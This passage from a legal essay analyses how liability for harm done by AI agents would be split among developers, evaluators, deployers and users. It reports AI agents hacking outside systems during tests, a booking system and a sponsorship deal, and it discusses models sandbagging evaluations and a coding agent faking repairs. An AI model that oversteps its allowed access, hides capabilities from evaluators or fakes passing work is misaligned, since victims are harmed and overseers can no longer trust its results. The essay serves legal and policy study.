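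Irregular could reply that Anthropic knew its own models, ran them without their usual filters and wrote the prompt that wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. The prompt also gave the internal addresses where Claude should look for the target, and in the vast majority of runs it stayed there. Irregular could also cite Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the conduct. Anthropic also admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its security drive earlier in the year missed "third-party evaluations above all" (Anthropic's August account).

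One of Irregular's better arguments is that the way Anthropic trained Claude is to blame. Irregular has weakened that argument by saying that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the hacked site was so easy to break into. Anthropic's later finding that its models had been reckless supports the argument better than Irregular's own account does.

Both companies might tell a jury that the break-ins were hard to spot. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of hacking. It also says it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. This explains why nobody noticed, but it also makes the open connection harder to excuse, because testers who can't expect to catch a break-in from the logs have more reason to check the connection before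 they start. Either company could have checked it.

A jury would probably find both Anthropic and Irregular at fault. Anthropic concedes that measures "on both our side and our partner's" could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Irregular's lawyers would also quote Anthropic's statement that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that sentence describes how Anthropic is organising repairs and is a weak admission of fault. Each company's share of the fault would depend on what the two had told each other about the connection, and neither has published the contract or the emails. Anthropic says METR has agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts. METR's findings could help settle the point.

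The parties would also dispute the victim's percentage of fault. Irregular says the site its customers' models attacked "lacked several common security practices". A defendant would argue that this made the victim partly to blame, since a careful business protects itself against hackers of every kind. The victim would answer that it had no dealings with the testers and that its weak security endangered nobody else. A jury might well assign the victim close to the 10% in the example.

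A victim in a several-liability state could try to make Anthropic pay Irregular's share too. A company that hires an independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. Courts make an exception for work that is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions, and a hacking test on an unreleased model arguably qualifies. If the exception applied, the evaluator's fault would count as the developer's own, so the developer in the example would owe the full $9 million even under several liability.

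Anthropic now sets a clearer standard for the evaluators that work for it. It asks them to cut off internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. An evaluator that agreed to these terms and skipped a step would probably bear more of the blame, as would a developer that never asked whether the evaluator had followed them.

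The outsiders who wrote ExploitGym's tasks would probably bear a very small share of any loss. Their position differs from Irregular's because OpenAI ran those tasks on its own network. Writing a task that turns out to be unsolvable may be careless, but the writers had no say in what the agents could reach or how long they kept trying.

### When the evaluator passes an unsafe model

An evaluator can also do harm by reporting a wrong result. Suppose Irregular reports that a new model can't carry out a multi-stage cyberattack, but the model was sandbagging. The developer releases it with light filters, a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. Courts are slower to impose liability on someone who, like the evaluator here, failed to find a danger than on someone who caused one.

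The patient's family would rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second)*. It covers a person who performs a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is needed to protect third parties. If that person is careless and a third party suffers physical harm as a result, the third party can sue if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
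- The person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party.
- The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the service.

For example, a lift inspector who misses a frayed cable may not have increased the risk, because the cable was just as frayed before the visit. But if the building's owner kept the lift running because of the inspector's report, an injured passenger can base a claim on the third condition.

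The family would make the same argument about the hospital attack. The developer kept its filters light because, according to the report, the model lacked the skill. Irregular describes its evaluations as a way of "determining whether a model poses a security concern", which supports the claim that it should have known outsiders depended on them.

Irregular would reply that it had measured one skill under agreed conditions, and that the developer runs its own tests, decided to release the model and chose its filters. It could add that even specialists often fail to detect sandbagging, so a wrong result doesn't prove that it tested carelessly. That is a strong defence unless the evaluator skipped a known check or ignored signs of gaming in its own transcripts. The family would also have to show that a correct report would have led to stronger filters, and that those filters would have stopped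 this criminal.

*Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) concerns an evaluator that publicly endorsed a product. A woman bought shoes with *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, slipped on a vinyl floor while wearing them, and sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher. She alleged that Hearst had either not examined the shoes or done so carelessly. A California appeals court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead because Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner and profited from the seal. The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable because it hadn't made or supplied the shoes.

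A confidential report to a developer is not much like the magazine's seal in *Hanberry*. The comparison is closer if the developer publishes the result with the evaluator's agreement and a business buys the model because of it. The evaluator would argue that it published a measurement and stated its limits, whereas the magazine told shoppers that the product was good. An evaluator that wants to avoid liability under *Hanberry* would say what it tested and avoid words such as "safe".

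The court in *Hanberry* also limited the claim to faults in the shoes' general design or materials. It didn't think an endorser should be liable for one badly made pair. This limit would seldom help an AI evaluator, because a model's hidden fault is in every copy.

The European breast implant litigation involved an evaluator whose approval the law required. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified the manufacturer's quality system, and the manufacturer could not have sold the implants in the EU without that certification. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined the implants or the manufacturer's business records.

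In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a German patient's case, that a body certifying medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect the products. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its role. The court left liability to national law. The patient lost, but Germany's highest civil court held in another case in 2020 that a careless certifier could be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

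The manufacturer deceived TÜV Rheinland, much as a model that recognises a test can deceive its evaluator. The 2017 ruling suggests a sensible rule for both situations. An evaluator that finds nothing suspicious would not have to assume that the model is hiding something, but one that reads "this looks like a test" in the model's written reasoning would have to investigate. Irregular could still argue that its case differs from TÜV Rheinland's, because no American law required a developer to obtain Irregular's approval.

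A practical argument for limiting evaluators' liability is that a firm that earns $200,000 for a test but could owe $3 million for a mistake may stop testing, or insist that the developer indemnify it. But a developer usually chooses and pays its evaluator, so an evaluator that faces no liability has a reason to please its client. Making evaluators liable for carelessness, up to a sensible cap agreed with the developer, would partly address both problems, though the cap wouldn't bind an injured third party.

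### When the evaluator is a government

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and governments have legal protections that Irregular doesn't. In Britain these protections are modest, because since 1947 people have been able to sue the Crown for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a company. English courts are more willing to hold a public body liable for harm it caused than for failing to protect someone from a third party. The institute would therefore be more likely to be held liable for a test in which it gave a model internet access than for a report that missed a danger.

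An American victim would probably have to sue in England, because foreign governments are generally immune from suit in American courts, except for some torts committed in the United States. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because part of the wrong took place abroad. If an AI agent attacked a Maryland software maintainer's computer from London, the maintainer would face the same problem.

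Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the United States government is liable for its employees' negligence, except where they were exercising policy judgment. In *Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims by victims of aircraft fires over the government's certification of the planes, because the decision to rely on spot checks was a policy choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The Court let that claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

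A federal evaluator would probably be immune for deciding how many tasks to run or whether a test needed internet access. It might not be immune if its staff broke a written rule to seal the network before testing. The Federal Tort Claims Act also keeps the government's immunity for misrepresentation, which would defeat many claims by businesses that lost money by relying on a wrong evaluation result.

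If the evaluator in the $10 million example were immune, the victim's recovery would again depend on the state. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe the full $9 million and could recover none of it from the government. Under several liability, the victim would receive $6 million in a state that lets the jury assign fault to an immune body. Other states tell the jury to leave the immune body out. The developer's 60% and the victim's 10% would then count as six-sevenths and one-seventh of the fault, so the victim would receive $8.57 million.

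Immunity matters more when the evaluator made the main mistakes. A jury might assign 70% of the fault to a government body that deliberately left internet access open, as the AI Security Institute did in July, and only 20% to the developer. In a state that applies several liability and counts the government's share of fault, the victim would recover $2 million of a $10 million loss.

### The deployer that switched off the review

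Suppose the boiler company's coding agent came with a second program that reviews each code repair before anyone uses it. The developer recommended leaving it on, but the boiler company switched it off because it slowed the programmers down. The agent's faked repair then went into the boiler that scalded the tenant.

The tenant has little need to raise the reviewer's role, because the boiler company made and sold a dangerous boiler and is strictly liable for the injury however carefully it used the agent. The reviewer's role matters when the boiler company seeks contribution from the developer. In California, Assembly Bill 316 covers those who develop, modify or use an AI system, so neither company could use the agent's autonomy as a defense, though each could still argue that the other was at fault.

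The developer would argue that it supplied and recommended a working safeguard, and that it lost control of the agent once the deployer turned the safeguard off. It would add that the deployer had tested only ten temperatures on a program meant to prevent scalding. These are persuasive reasons to assign the deployer a large share of the loss, particularly if the switch carried a warning about what could go wrong.

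The boiler company would answer that the agent had reported a successful repair and that the developer knew its agents sometimes faked repairs. A manufacturer can expect customers to switch off a safeguard that slows them down, just as factory workers remove awkward guards from machines. If the setting that switched off the safeguard was labelled "faster mode", with no mention of faked results, the developer would again bear much of the blame.

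*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that a user's decision to let an agent work without review should count against the user if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A general permission wouldn't cover legally consequential acts that the user never had in mind. On this view, the boiler company would bear more of the loss if it had read a clear warning and then turned off the reviewer specifically for safety programs than if it had accepted a single setting for all its code.

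The developer would also have to prove that the reviewer would have prevented the injury. If the reviewer catches 80% of faked repairs, the boiler company probably caused the injury by switching it off, but if it catches only 40%, the injury would more likely than not have happened anyway. The developer has these figures, but using them is risky because they show that it knew its agent was faking repairs.

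The records of what the agent did would be the main evidence. Yao proposes that whichever company controls the logging keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and permissions. If records were missing, a court could draw conclusions against that company. For the boiler company, this would mean recording who switched off the reviewer and what the screen showed at the time.

An article from the Casualty Actuarial Society describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the basis that both Workday and the employers using its software could be directly liable for discriminatory hiring. The case concerns discrimination law, so it doesn't show what percentage each party would bear in a boiler case, but it suggests that a customer's decision to use a tool may not end the supplier's responsibility.

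### Users, modified models and open weights

The person who set the task may not be the deployer. Axios reported that a user in Australia asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had asked for something harmless and left the method to the agent.

Yao compares a user who specifies only the result to someone who hires an independent contractor. The hirer is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without suitable limits. Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man's request didn't authorise the sponsorship, but he might share the blame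 if he had knowingly given the agent power to make payments.

The comparison is weak in one respect. The law can let a person who hires a contractor escape liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao's approach works only if a developer or deployer is available to pay. The approach also gives less protection to a user who controls the method. If a programmer at the boiler company had typed "make these ten tests pass, however you do it", that instruction would be the developer's best evidence.

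Gabison and Xian extend the deployer's duties to agents that recruit other agents. If the first agent passes part of the work to an unsuitable one, Gabison and Xian think the better claim against the deployer is that it failed to supervise, rather than that it chose carelessly. How closely the deployer must supervise depends on the task. A boiler company, for example, would have to watch an agent editing a safety program more closely than one drafting an advertisement.

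Modifying a model can shift responsibility from the developer to the deployer. If the boiler company trains the agent further on its own code and this weakens the developer's safeguards, the developer can argue that its original model would not have faked the repair. Running both versions on the same repair would test this argument, which fails if the original fakes it too. If only the modified version does, the boiler company could still argue that the developer sold further training as a feature and should have warned that it weakens the safeguards.

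Under the EU's product liability directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't modify.

Open-weight models make the loss even harder to divide, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and change. Axios raises the case of a company harmed by an agent that another business built on a cloud-hosted open model, and asks who should pay. The developer can't see what users do with the model, switch off their copies or make them install a fix. The cloud company may know only that a customer has rented some machines. So the natural first defendant is the business that built the agent, since it chose the model and gave it access to tools.

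The developer might still owe a share. If it knew that its training had rewarded break-ins, a jury could find it careless to publish the weights, because published weights can't be recalled. The ease of removing an open model's safeguards makes a user who removes them more blameworthy, but it also gives a developer that knows about it less excuse for relying on them. The victim's main problem may be collecting the money. If the business is insolvent and the developer is a university, the choice between several and joint liability hardly matters.

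### Who should bear the largest share

Axios reports Anat Lior's view that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Whether she is right depends on which of several possible reasons justifies shifting the loss.

Dividing the loss by control assigns it to whoever could have changed what went wrong. The developer would pay most of the loss if training had rewarded the behavior, the evaluator if it had left a connection open, and the deployer if it had disabled a reviewer. This matches most people's sense of fairness and gives each company a reason to take care of what it controls. It works less well when a company gives up control on purpose, as the publisher of an open model does.

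A rule based on knowledge would usually make the developer pay more, because it has the training records and has seen more of the model's misconduct than anyone else. The California Attorney General relies on the developer's knowledge in the suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company was well aware of how unpredictable and destructive its models could be. But under such a rule, a company could lower its share of the loss by not investigating. Courts limit this by asking what the company should have known, but if nobody investigated, a victim may struggle to prove what an investigation would have found.

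Ability to insure is another reason to place the loss on the developer, which can spread the cost over many customers, while a small evaluator can't. But insurers have to be willing to sell the cover, and according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's article, the industry hasn't settled how to price or underwrite the risk from AI agents. Another problem is that this argument would make the richest company pay even where a deployer had ignored every warning.

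Gabison and Xian set out the case for dividing the loss by contract. Customers may be unable to detect or fix a defect in an agent, which suggests that the developer should pay. But a developer can't foresee every use its customers will find, so it may refuse to accept a risk it can't measure. The two sides can bargain over who bears the risk, provided that legislators and courts first make clear who is liable when there is no contract.

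A contract can also require a supplier to tell a victim about an incident the victim might not otherwise discover. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only when something else prompted it to. The firm suggests asking whether agreements with model providers and evaluators require notice when an incident in a supplier's environment reaches the customer's systems.

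Strangers such as Hugging Face's users or the scalded tenant can't bargain beforehand, so contract is a poor way to decide what they receive. Lior's position combined with joint and several liability serves them better, because the victim collects from the developer, which can usually pay, and the developer recovers what it can from an evaluator or deployer that was also at fault. The developer sometimes ends up paying for another party's carelessness, as with the $2.5 million in the example, but it chose its evaluator and could have insisted on insurance. That justification doesn't apply to a government evaluator or to someone who downloads an open model.

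If two companies are liable for the same damage under the EU directive, the victim can recover all of it from either, and national law decides how the companies then divide the loss. A developer in Munich couldn't reduce what it owed the tenant by pointing out that the boiler company had switched off the reviewer, because a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. The tenant's own carelessness could reduce it, but the developer couldn't use a contract to exclude its liability to the tenant.

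The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that company. Evaluators aren't on the directive's list of liable businesses unless they also make or supply the product, so a claim against an evaluator for a careless test would have to rest on national fault law.

### Shields for developers that pass outside verification

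Some legislators have considered protecting a developer from lawsuits if an independent body has approved its model. California's Senate Bill 813 began with such a proposal, and its 2025 version offered a "certification shield". The law firm Pillsbury describes the shield as a defence against certain civil claims for developers if private organisations designated by the attorney general had certified their systems.

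The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted version apparently lacks the shield, since a summary from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office lists no defence for developers. The summary describes a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, with rules on their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The governor also signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

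A Californian developer that passes such a check in 2027 could still show the result to a jury as evidence of care. A plaintiff could use the same law against a verification organisation, since a court could judge a careless assessment against the law's rules on expertise and methods.

The idea of a liability shield could return. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals for outside assessment. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would set up a federal framework for independent verification, according to Fathom (2026), which supports the bill. It isn't clear whether the bill would limit developers' liability.

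Supporters of a shield can argue that it gives developers a reason to accept outside tests that the law doesn't require. The main argument against it is that a developer whose model had gamed the verifier's tests would be protected from claims over the danger the verifier missed. In the $10 million example, a complete shield for the developer would leave the victim with only the evaluator's $0.5 million.

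American law on medical devices suggests a narrower version. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims over its safety. The court had refused similar protection in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) for a device that had gone through a lighter review, which took regulators about 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for a full one. A legislature that followed this example would reserve any shield for models that had passed a demanding test, including a serious search for sandbagging. It would also withdraw the shield from a developer that knew of gaming and didn't tell the verifier.
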